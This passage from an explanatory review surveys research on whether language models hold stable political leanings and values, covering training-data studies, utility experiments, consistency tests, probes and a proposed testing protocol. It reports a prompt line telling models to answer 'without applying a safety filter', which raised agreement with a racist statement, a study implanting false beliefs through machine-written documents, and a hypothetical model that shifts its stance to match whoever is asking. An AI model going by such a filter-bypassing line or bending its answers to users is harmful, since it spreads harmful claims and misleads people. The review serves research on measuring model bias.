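| Main web text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Filtered text at the end of the first stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Ratings | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The post-training data contained less political content than the web text, but that content leaned much further left. If this pattern holds elsewhere, pretraining could set the direction of a political leaning and post-training could strengthen it.

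The strong correlations don't show which text was responsible. They are based on eight issues, and the different collections mostly take the same side on all eight. Even the training texts of unrelated models had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. A model that leans left on these issues will therefore correlate strongly with almost any of the collections, including ones it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that the link is associative, not causal, and that they could follow only one family of models through all the stages.

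Another study suggests that models' leanings come from the first stage of training. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases with their training text and found no significant correlation with the text used in post-training. But all the models were post-trained, so the study couldn't show how they would have answered before post-training.

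### Does training for truth move a model left?

One popular explanation for left-wing scores is that on some questions, such as whether humans are warming the climate, the left-wing position in American politics is closer to the scientific consensus. A model that learns the facts may therefore score as left-wing even if neither its training text nor its raters are biased.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three existing reward models, which are programs trained to score replies so that the scores can guide an assistant's training. These three had been trained on ordinary human ratings. The researchers had them score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics, and all three gave higher average scores to the left-wing statements.

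The researchers then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of an open base model called Pythia and four sets of facts, including facts about science, everyday life and entries in Wikipedia. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored the left-wing statements higher than the right-wing ones, and the leaning was usually stronger in larger models.

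Fulay and colleagues checked whether political content or writing style in the training sets could explain the leaning. Political content made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and they removed what they found before training. Style could matter if, for instance, false statements and right-wing statements both contained more negations. A very simple program that uses only short sequences of words reproduced the leaning for one of the four sets but not clearly for the others. The researchers did not determine the cause.

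The models trained for truth seem to have learned something besides truth. If their leaning came from agreement with experts, it should be strongest where there are facts to get right. It was strong on climate change in the models trained on ordinary ratings, but in the models trained for truth, the published coefficients show the strongest preference for the left on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values. The same models preferred the right-wing side on the death penalty, which scientific facts can't settle either, and, by small margins, on taxation and three other topics. The most likely source of these preferences is associations that Pythia had learned earlier. Ceron and colleagues' sample of the text used to train Pythia had 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

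GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, which is another possible source of error. If it wrote the left-wing ones slightly more carefully, a program that rewards careful writing would look left-wing. Expert consensus may still be one cause of the leaning in finished assistants, and probably a large one on climate questions, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### Raters, company policy or the surrounding culture?

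Other researchers look to a model's makers for the cause. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* by Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues, who asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. Because this method doesn't ask for opinions, a rule against volunteering them should affect it less than it would affect a quiz. The method relies on each model to judge its own writing, though, and a model may not detect its own slant.

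Western models tended to be more positive about figures associated with human rights and inclusivity, while Chinese models were more favourable to figures associated with state stability and more critical of dissidents. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini showed a strong preference for progressive values and environmentalism, while xAI's Grok tended towards conservative nationalism. De Bie told Dolan that the models' viewpoints fit "what are commonly perceived to be the ideological views of their creators", but added that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

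The differences within countries suggest that each company's choices matter as well as the national culture. But the study compared finished products, so it can't separate the effects of the web text a company selects, the people it hires as raters and the rules it writes. The same model also portrayed people differently when asked in Chinese than in English, which points to the training text, since the company and its rules stay the same.

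Company policy doesn't easily explain why assistants from so many different developers lean left on quizzes. Rozado suggests that ChatGPT's early popularity may have played a part. Many developers trained their own models on ChatGPT's output, and its habits may have spread that way. WildChat describes an example, in which models trained on GPT-3.5's replies also learned its neutrality. Rozado doubts that training on ChatGPT's output explains the lean of every model he tested. He also suggests that raters and instructions reflect common cultural norms that aren't explicitly political, and that models generalise from these norms to political questions.

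Comparing a model before and after post-training can separate only some of these causes. If the base model answers coherently and already leans left, as OLMo 3 did, the web text is at least partly responsible. If a coherent base model is neutral and the assistant isn't, something in post-training caused the change. The comparison can't show whether that was the examples, the ratings or the rules, because the finished assistant was trained with all of them. It also can't isolate expert consensus, since experts influence both what people write on the web and what raters and companies consider correct.

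Testing versions of a model saved between the steps of post-training helps narrow down which step changed its answers, and changing one ingredient at a time, as Bhatia and colleagues did, narrows down the cause further. To separate the raters' influence from that of company policy, a developer could post-train two copies of one base model with the same examples and rules, but use ratings from Democrats for one and from Republicans for the other. If the copies' scores on a political quiz then differed by more than scores vary between repeated training runs, the raters would be the cause.

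## Is there a stable set of values behind the answers?

Training could leave a model with hundreds of unrelated habits, such as replying warily about markets and encouragingly about immigration. It could also produce a ranking of better and worse outcomes that influences answers to many different questions. Only such a ranking would be a set of values in the ordinary sense. Two teams looked for one in early 2025, using some of the same models, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

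### Giving every outcome a number

The best evidence for organised values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and swapped the order of the outcomes, which gave them a probability for each choice.

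They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each of them half of the time.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently preferred $10,000 to a car, and the car to $1,000. Suppose it chose the $10,000 in 84% of the first comparisons and the car in 98% of the second, and that every variance is 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. Since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98, the $10,000 is 1 unit above the car, and the car is 2 units above the $1,000. Only the differences matter, so we can set the car at 0, which puts the $10,000 at 1 and the $1,000 at −2. The two sums of money are 3 units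 apart, so we can predict that GPT-4o would choose the larger one 99.9% of the time. If it chose the $1,000 instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no ranking could fit all three choices.

A respondent that flips a coin for every answer produces such a circle in a quarter of all triples. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted the rest of its choices more accurately when the model was larger. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1.

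The utilities were also somewhat connected to the models' free-text answers. The researchers asked which painting a model would save from a museum fire, then compared its reply with the utilities of the possible paintings. On questions like this, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings also stayed similar across seven languages, across different wordings and option labels, and after long stretches of unrelated software code.

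But a model can rank outcomes coherently without having values of its own. To put a fall in global poverty above an asteroid strike, or $500,000 above $10, it only has to predict what most people would say. The researchers partly guarded against this by asking more questions about outcomes whose estimated utilities were close together. Still, larger models are also better at working out the sensible answer, which could explain much of the rise in coherence. A recommendation default would also pass the test, because consistent advice doesn't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

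### When the preference is weak or sensitive

When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 50% for each, and interpret the habit as a learned way of expressing indifference. Averaging is sensible, since it makes the utilities fit better, and $3,000 does lie between the two sums about which GPT-4o had a clear preference. But the word "learned" claims more than the data require. Suppose the model simply has a constant pull towards the label A:

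logit P(A) = preference for the outcome labelled A + pull towards A.

When a model's preference is weaker than its pull toward a label, the pull decides the answer. This produces the same pattern without the model expressing anything by it. In a quiz given in a single order, a label can therefore decide every item on which the model has only a slight preference.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales. With four options and no neutral one, it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

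The two results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues had already written that the model might deny such a preference if asked directly. GPT-4o may have no preference until a tester forces one, or it may have a slight preference but have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to an obviously sensitive question.

The size of the exchange rate is easier to question. The researchers describe the utility of saving N lives in a country as a·ln(N) + b, where a measures how much the number of lives matters and b depends on the country. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth as much as

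N = e^(d/a)

One Japanese life is then worth e^(d/a) American lives, where d is the difference between the two countries' values of b. If d is small, say 0.23, one Japanese life is worth about 1.26 American lives when a = 1 and about ten when a = 0.1. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries in a model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives.

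A better test would offer the neutral option when the numbers of lives are unequal, for example one life in Japan against five in the United States. A model that values all lives equally should choose to save the five. If it still answers "No preference", it is probably reacting to the subject rather than comparing the outcomes.

### How far small changes move the answers

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested consistency more broadly, putting about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several large models, including GPT-4o. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. The models were relatively consistent on all of these, though more so on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such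 as euthanasia. Base models were more consistent than post-trained ones, but this may not indicate more stable values, because a model that always splits its probability evenly between the options is also perfectly consistent.

Khan and colleagues found much less stability. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied the format by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's full wording instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. Changing a question's format could therefore shift a model's answer by more than the typical difference between countries.

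This benchmark makes the shifts look larger than they are. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. Differences between countries are also small because each country's figure is an average. A person who took the survey twice might also shift by a third of a step, but the study doesn't test this.

The same researchers also tested the models less directly, by having them judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated one version against the other. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. So did casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

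Khan and colleagues describe such changes as trivial, but I think some are reasonable grounds for a different answer. Writing out reasons can improve a judgement, and a career coach may look for different things in a letter than an employer does. Reversing a list of options is no reason to change an answer, so the results from reversed lists are better evidence against stable values. Khan and colleagues accept that stability may hold in particular circumstances and don't claim that surveys of models are worthless.

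### Rankings and ratings

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measure stability. Suppose a model rates three policies 1, 2 and 3, then rates them 2, 3 and 4 after a change of layout. The correlation between the two sets is 1, although every rating has risen by one point. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations, and they align the average utilities before comparing them, so their method can't detect a shift that affects all the answers equally. Pairwise choices wouldn't reveal such a shift anyway, because they show only how the options compare with each other. The average shifts that Khan and colleagues report would include it, but they don't show whether the model's ranking has changed.

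So a model could have a fairly stable ranking of outcomes but an unstable way of turning it into ratings. That would fit the large response biases Meyer and colleagues found on personality tests. It would also mean Khan and colleagues' warning applies more directly to a political quiz, which calculates its coordinates from ratings. The two teams also asked about different things, and a stable preference for $10,000 over a car is little evidence of a model's views on religion or the family.

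### The same model on another day

People's personality scores should be similar from one week to the next. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) ran an early test of this with language models in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*. They gave seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart, testing GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, in June 2024. They prompted the models to pretend to be human.

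The researchers compared the answers item by item, using a coefficient that equals 1 when the answers agree perfectly. They counted a scale as at least fairly stable if the coefficient was 0.50 or more and its confidence interval excluded zero. Llama 3 met this standard on 17 of 21 scales and GPT-4o on 16, but GPT-4 met it on only 6 and Google's Gemini on 5.

Some of the failures are probably due to the coefficient. Suppose a model answers 2 to all seven items of a scale on the first day and to six of them on the second. Six of the seven answers match, but the coefficient is 0 because it depends on differences between the items, and the first day's answers have none. For a scale about how much respondents care what others think of them, the coefficient was zero or impossible to calculate in six of the seven models.

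The study also doesn't test change over time in the human sense. A person has new experiences in five days, but nobody updated these models between the tests. The differences came from chance in how the models produce text, or possibly from the apps around them. The models that did badly were inconsistent from one run to the next, and might have been just as inconsistent if the tests had been a few minutes apart.

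### Fourteen languages and three levels of precision

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of political scores much more thoroughly. They gave the Political Compass to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model, they drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other details. They repeated this at three levels of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

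They also submitted 372 random sets of answers to work out how the website calculates its scores. Only 18 of the 62 propositions affect the economic axis, so each has a large effect on the score. Random answers give economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single economic score of −2 is weak evidence of any leaning. A respondent that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis but a fairly authoritarian 4.36 on the social one.

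To cancel out such habits, the researchers reversed the labels and the option order in a balanced way. They counted how often a model's most likely answer was left-wing on economic propositions and libertarian on social ones. A model whose answers didn't depend on the content would score 50%.

| Model | Left-wing answers, economic items | Libertarian answers, social items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
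| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

The smallest Gemma model came out at the centre of the compass because its answers were unrelated to the propositions. In both families, larger models leaned left more consistently, but even the largest gave three right-wing answers in ten. These figures are averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether a model has a stable set of mixed opinions, always taking the left-wing side on the same 70% of propositions, or an unstable leaning, taking that side 70% of the time on every proposition.

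The choice of language often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, and quantization had the smallest effect. A leaning that also appears in Slovenian and Persian translations is unlikely to come from one English phrase. Lowering the temperature didn't make the scores more reliable, because the answers varied less from run to run but became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A tester who gets the same score ten times at temperature 0 may get a different one after changing a few words.

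One prompt told the model to accept each proposition's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models first answered in free text, the prompt raised their agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a scale with three steps from end to end. The researchers picked this example afterwards because the change was so large, so it isn't typical. But it suggests that a single line in a prompt can override even an answer that developers presumably care a lot about.

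### Asking the model to be someone else

Debevc and colleagues also told the models to adopt political personas. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. As with an assigned personality, these scores are little evidence of the model's own position, but they show that it can produce very different economic scores on request.

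When Gemma 3 27B was asked to be a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers on economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-wing answers fell only from 71% to 64%. On social propositions, it stayed about as libertarian as before. A tester who looked only at the distance from the centre would miss that the model was mostly giving milder versions of its usual answers.

Example answers can also shift a model's political answers without telling it to play a role. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They measured the gap between a model's answers after a left-wing prompt and after a right-wing one. This gap shows how much the model's answers can shift, but not its political position.

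Telling models in the system prompt to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person had little effect on most of them. But putting left-wing or right-wing example answers before each question shifted many models' answers, mainly on economic freedom. The shift grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

The researchers then reversed the questions, so that "yes" supported less freedom instead of more. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano and Google's small Gemma 2 still shifted in the expected direction, but those from most of the other models shifted the opposite way. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data included similar questionnaires, or that the models answered the reversed questions with less restraint. A simpler explanation may be that the examples changed how readily a model answered "yes" to any question. Reversing the questions would then make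 the same change look like a shift to the other side.

The last experiment mixed both kinds of question and used six languages. GPT-5 mini's and GPT-5 nano's answers shifted noticeably in all six, while Llama 3.3 70B's hardly shifted in English. Llama may simply have made less use of the examples, so this result doesn't show that it has firmer convictions.

### Signs of values inside the model

If a model has organised values, its activations should contain some trace of them. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple probes to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's activations as it processed the description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. So the models represent something closely related to their own rankings. But this might only be how desirable people generally find an outcome, which any good model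 of human text should encode.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small open models to write as various members of the US Congress. Linear probes (weighted sums of activations) on certain components, mostly in the middle layers, could predict how liberal or conservative each lawmaker's voting record was. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets when the models wrote in the outlets' styles. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction the probes had found, the text became more liberal or more conservative.

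This last step shows that the models use the representation when they write. It is strong evidence that models have an internal scale from liberal to conservative, but not that they have a position on it themselves. The models needed the scale to imitate both a conservative senator and a liberal one. Political scientists have such a scale too, and we can't infer how they vote from it.

A tester could look for a model's own position by reading the probe while the assistant answers ordinary questions without a persona. If the reading stayed similar across topics and conversations, and deliberately shifting it changed the answers, that would suggest a stable internal leaning. Even then, the probe might be detecting the style of the answers, since a cautious, inclusive tone is more common among some politicians than others.

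### Direction, position and resistance to argument

A model has a stable direction if it stays on the same side of the centre when the test changes, and a stable position if its score also stays about the same. For large models, the evidence for a stable direction is fairly good. The rewordings that Röttger and colleagues tried moved scores by about three points but never across the centre, and in the larger Gemma and Qwen models the leaning persisted across changes of language and layout. The evidence for a stable position is poor. A claim that a model is left of centre is therefore more reliable than a claim that it is half a point to the left of another model.

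A model might give the same answer in 14 languages and still abandon it as soon as a user asks "Are you sure?" The tests of language and layout don't measure resistance to argument, because nobody in them disagrees with the model. Most studies of quizzes never challenge an answer, but Khetan and Khetan put pressure on models in role-played scenarios and found that the models' political alignment hardly moved.

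The most careful work on this question concerns facts rather than politics. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained models on machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true, then tested how deeply the models had absorbed it. They checked whether the models used the claim in problems several steps removed from it, whether they kept to it when challenged directly and when scrutinizing it themselves, and whether probes showed that they represented it like real knowledge.

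The implanted claims often passed, but they were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge. This suggests that a new belief holds better if it fits what the model already represents. Stating the claim in the prompt or editing a few of the model's internal numbers didn't work nearly as well.

Political opinions may not behave the same way. A model can check a false date against many other facts it has learned, but it can't do the same with the claim that equality matters more than liberty. An implanted opinion might last longer because nothing contradicts it, or give way sooner because nothing supports it. A tester could find out by implanting opposite opinions in two copies of one model and giving both the same counterarguments.

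### Why a stable answer may still be a default

A model's weights stay the same between conversations unless its developer changes them, so any habit that training has made strong enough will be stable. For example, many assistants end their replies by offering more help, and they may do so in every language and after quantization, but we wouldn't call that a belief. Stability can show that an answer doesn't depend entirely on one wording or option label, but either a belief or a trained default could produce that stability.

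After Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to change its preferences, its free-text answers matched its preferences less often. They used another model to simulate a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen to represent the public, and recorded how the assembly would choose between outcomes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these choices. On choices it hadn't seen, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In free text, it named its highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training.

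Brief training thus replaced one set of preferences with another that was almost as closely connected to the model's free answers. The researchers present this as a way to control a model's values, but these figures fit equally well with describing it as installing new defaults.

Extreme stability can even be evidence that a model doesn't believe what it says. If a user presents good evidence for rent control, a model that repeats its original objections word for word is more stable than one that revises its answer, but it behaves less like someone who holds a belief about the policy.

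## Which checks separate beliefs, framing and trained defaults?

Suppose a tester gives three hypothetical models the Political Compass statement "The rich are too highly taxed", and all three usually disagree. Model F disagrees because of how the tester framed the question, Model D because of a trained default, and Model B because of a belief-like disposition. The tester can only infer these causes from the replies.

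The table gives made-up results for seven checks. Each score is the percentage of replies that reject the view that the rich are overtaxed, minus the percentage that support it. Scores range from +100 (every reply rejects the view) to −100 (every reply supports it), and neutral replies pull the score towards 0. Each score comes from 100 replies, so a score of +80 has a standard error of about 6 points, and differences of 5 points in the table could easily be chance.

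| Check (invented numbers) | Model F | Model D | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original statement | +70 | +90 | +80 |
| 1. Reversed statement | +65 | +90 | +75 |
| 2. Lowest and highest of 12 versions | −60 to +85 | +80 to +95 | +65 to +85 |
| 3. Open question, no demand for a stance | +5 | +60 | +55 |
| 4. Advice to a voter | −10 | +85 | +70 |
| 4. Prediction of most voters (a poll gives +30) | +30 | +70 | +35 |
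| 4. Playing a voter who wants lower taxes | −85 | −80 | −90 |
| 5. The base model | 0 | +5 | +40 |
| 6. Budget tasks in new conversations | 0 | +10 | +60 |
| 7. After good evidence for lower taxes | −70 | +85 | +30 |
| 7. After bare insistence on lower taxes | −75 | +85 | +75 |
| 7. After good evidence for higher taxes | +90 | +90 | +90 |

### Reversing and rewording the statement

The tester first gives each model the original statement and a reversed one, "The rich are not taxed enough", with the answer options in both orders. A model that ticks "disagree" regardless of the statement would score +100 on the original and −100 on the reversal. All three models pass, so their answers depend on what the statement says, but this check can't distinguish between a framing effect, a trained default and a belief.

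The reversal can also mislead. Somebody who thinks the rich pay about the right amount would reject both statements, which would be wrongly scored as response bias. Adding a third statement, "The rich pay about the right amount of tax", would help distinguish this view from response bias.

Next the tester writes the question in four wordings and attributes each to a user who reveals nothing, a union member and a business owner, which makes 12 versions. Model F averages +70 for the anonymous user, +80 for the union member and −45 for the business owner, while its averages for the four wordings differ by at most about 10 points. Nearly all the variation therefore comes from who is asking. If the tester had varied only the wording, Model F would have looked as steady as the other two. *AI Pandering (2026)* extends this approach to whole conversations, in which language models pose as users with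 different political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok.

A study can therefore report very stable scores because it varied something that barely affects them. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the Political Compass and two similar online tests, SapplyValues and 8Values, using ten introductions with the same meaning. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, differences between the models explained 96.9% of the variation and differences between the introductions only 0.5%. But the researchers did not reword the test statements, because they held that a reworded test would need validating again.

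Percentages like these also depend on which models the tester compares. Suppose the seven models' average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 3.1% of variation that differences between models don't explain then amounts to a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the models were more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same unexplained variation would be 22% of the total. Testers should report the variation in points as well as in percentages.

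### Open answers and other roles

In the third check, the tester asks what the model thinks about how much tax the rich pay, without offering options or demanding a stance. The question must be worded neutrally. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, the forum post that reran The Washington Post's test, criticises a question about whether the government should decide what colleges teach or academic freedom should "prevail", because most conservatives would deny that they oppose academic freedom.

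Models D and B still reject the view that the rich are overtaxed, though less often, so the forced choice didn't create their leaning. Model F drops to +5. A score near 0 is hard to interpret, because developers train assistants to be neutral. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the company has rewarded Claude for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A balanced overview from such a model can be a trained default, just like a one-sided answer.

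The tester then asks about the same issue in three other ways, requesting advice ("Should I vote to cut the top rate of tax?"), a prediction ("What do most voters think?") and a role-played answer ("How would a voter who wants lower taxes answer?"). Advice and opinion are nearly the same thing on a political question, so a match between them in Models B and D means little. The predictions are more useful because they can be compared with the invented poll. Model B comes close to it, but Model D overshoots by 40 points, perhaps because its usual answer affected its estimate of other people's views. This is only weak evidence of a default, since people also tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

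All three models argue for lower taxes when they play a voter who wants them, so being unable to argue the other side doesn't explain why any of them rejects the statement.

### The model before post-training

If the base models answer coherently, the fifth check suggests that post-training gave Model D its leaning and strengthened one that Model B already had. This indicates when each leaning appeared, but not whether it is a belief.

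Testers often have to skip this check because most commercial developers keep their base models private. Sakhawat and colleagues could run it on only two models, both from Meta's Llama 3 family. They treated the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. After post-training, the larger model's economic score moved from −0.49 to −4.24 and the smaller one's from −0.62 to −0.99. On the social axis, both base models looked strongly libertarian (−4.31 and −4.62), and post-training moved them towards the centre.

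That second result doesn't fit the usual account, in which neutral base models become left-libertarian assistants, but it may be due to the method. If a base model makes little use of a statement's content, taking its most likely option can turn a slight bias towards one label into the same answer to every statement, which can put its score far from the centre of the Political Compass. The two base models' nearly identical coordinates would fit this explanation but don't prove it. The tester should also give the base model the reversed statement, and discard its score if the answer doesn't flip.

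### Behaviour and counter-arguments

The sixth check uses new conversations so that the quiz can't prime the model. The tester asks for help with work where the opinion should matter, such as ranking ways to close a budget gap or reviewing a party's tax plan. The score measures how often the model treats higher taxes on the rich as a good option rather than a bad one. Model B scores +60 and Model D +10, although the two were almost indistinguishable on the quiz.

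The choice of task matters in these checks. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models label the slant of 1,063 news articles, from far left to far right, and compared the labels with published ratings of the news outlets. The models recognised far-left articles much more accurately than far-right ones. But a model's economic score on the Political Compass didn't predict its errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.855), and its score for cultural progressivism didn't significantly predict the gap in accuracy between far-left and far-right articles (p = 0.066).

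The researchers fairly conclude that they found no evidence of a link, but the test had little chance of finding one. Nearly all the models scored in the same quarter of the Political Compass, and with 26 models a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. Recognising slant is also largely a skill. A socialist can spot a far-right article, and there is no particular reason why someone's view of income tax should make them worse at it. A budget task is a better test because a model's opinions should change the result.

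Finally, the tester argues with the model in three separate conversations, giving evidence for lower taxes in one, giving evidence for higher taxes in another, and only insisting that the rich are overtaxed in the third. Model F shifts toward the tester's position whether the tester gives evidence or only insists. Model D repeats its answer in all three conversations. Model B moves from +80 to +30 when it is given good evidence for lower taxes but hardly moves when the tester only insists.

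The tester needs arguments from both sides because a model that changes its answer after a good right-wing argument may be open to evidence in general, or may just accept that side more easily. The two sets of evidence must also be equally strong. The tester's own politics could affect that judgement, so one solution is to have people from both parties rate the arguments beforehand. Models B and D start too close to +100 for the evidence for higher taxes to move them much, so the tester should repeat the check on a statement where they lean the other way.

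Pressing a model to decide is no substitute for testing its stance with counter-arguments. In Khetan and Khetan's study, three language models rated how firmly the tested models committed to a stance. The average rose from 3.08 out of 5 on a direct question to 4.47 in role-played scenarios. But the scenarios asked the models for their "non-negotiables" with a deadline approaching, so the instructions called for firmer answers.

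### Reading the results

Model F's answer is a framing effect, because it changes sides depending on the user. Model D's is a trained default, because it survives every change of wording but has little influence on budget work and doesn't respond to evidence. Model B's fits the working definition of belief, because it carries over to other tasks and responds to reasons more than to pressure. Almost all the evidence that separates Models D and B comes from the last two checks, and studies of political quizzes rarely run either.

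Real results will often be less clear-cut. Suppose a fourth model, Model U, scores +80 on the original statement and stays between +60 and +90 across the 12 versions. It scores +55 in budget tasks but 0 when it reviews company plans that depend on tax policy. Its score drops to +40 after good evidence for lower taxes and to +50 after insistence without evidence.

With 100 replies each and no neutral ones, the difference between those last two scores is 10 points with a standard error of about 13, so the tester can't tell whether evidence affects Model U more than pressure does. Collecting 1,000 replies for each would reduce the standard error to about 4 points, which would probably be enough to tell. The larger sample wouldn't explain why the opinion appears in public budgets but not in company plans. Training might have given Model U a habit tied to texts about public finance, or Model U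 might be in one of the in-between states that Schwitzgebel describes in people. The tester should report that the answer is stable across wordings and carries over to one kind of task, and that the cause is unknown.

### Tests that don't rely on a quiz

The whole plan takes about 2,200 replies for each statement and model. Some researchers and developers prefer to score the text that models write in response to requests, which covers more topics but fewer of the checks.

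The test in *Only a Little to the Left* stays closest to a questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues took 89 statements from the Political Compass and from the political items of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They had GPT-4 write a reworded and a reversed version of each, and combined them with ten introductions, nine of which allowed a free answer. A classifier sorted 88,110 replies from 11 models into agreement, disagreement and neutrality, with a further label for unrelated replies. Let L be the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement on left-wing statements, and R the same figure for right-wing ones. Then

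bias = (R − L)/2,

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For example, a model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10% has an L of 0.7. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its R is −0.3 and its bias is −0.5. A model that agrees with everything has an L and an R of 1 and scores 0, so yes-saying cancels out.

GPT-4 scored near the centre and GPT-3.5 clearly on the left, but GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass statements than on the survey's. The two sets of statements ranked about 85% of model pairs in the same order on economics and 80% on culture. As an example of the difference, Faulborn and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support and that the government should do more to provide for everyone. They attribute the difference to framing, but plenty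 of people hold both views, so the two statements may measure different opinions.

The models are old. The researchers also dropped about a third of the replies because the classifier was less than 90% confident about them. Hedged replies are presumably the hardest to classify, so dropping them could make the remaining replies look more one-sided. This weakness in the scoring would affect newer models too.

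For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) filtered 1.77 million opening prompts from real user conversations and extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, one of which asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the issue. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative phrasing, which makes about 2.5 million possible prompts. They ran 636,000 of these on each of ten models. Llama 3.1 70B then rated the stance of each reply on five levels, from only positive to only negative, with refusals kept separate.

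When the request was neutral, each model took the same stance in at least half of its replies about an issue, for at least 70% of the issues. That stance could be neutral, as it usually was for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the ethics of abortion. But GPT-4o mini took a consistently positive or negative stance on 111 of the 212 issues, and nearly always wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language. The models usually complied when a request specified a side, but the stronger a model's default stance on an issue, the harder it was to steer away from it.

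Röttger and colleagues tested whether these stances were partisan by comparing the models with US voters on the 20 issues that matched questions on iSideWith, a website where people vote on political issues. On a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour), the models differed from Democrats by 0.27 on average and from Republicans by 0.77. The models sometimes went further than either party, as on the death penalty, where they were around −0.5 and Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04).

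Of the four tests, this one gives the best evidence about what users get when they ask for help with writing. It covers only English, its voters chose to take part in a website poll, and its 20 issues don't represent American politics. The phrasing may also affect the results, because "helping the homeless" invites a positive essay from almost anyone, and a blog post about a policy often promotes it, whatever the writer thinks. Röttger and colleagues say their results can't show what causes the partisan leaning. The test therefore can't separate a trained default from a belief, but it does show how far a leaning carries over into ordinary work.

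### The developers' own tests

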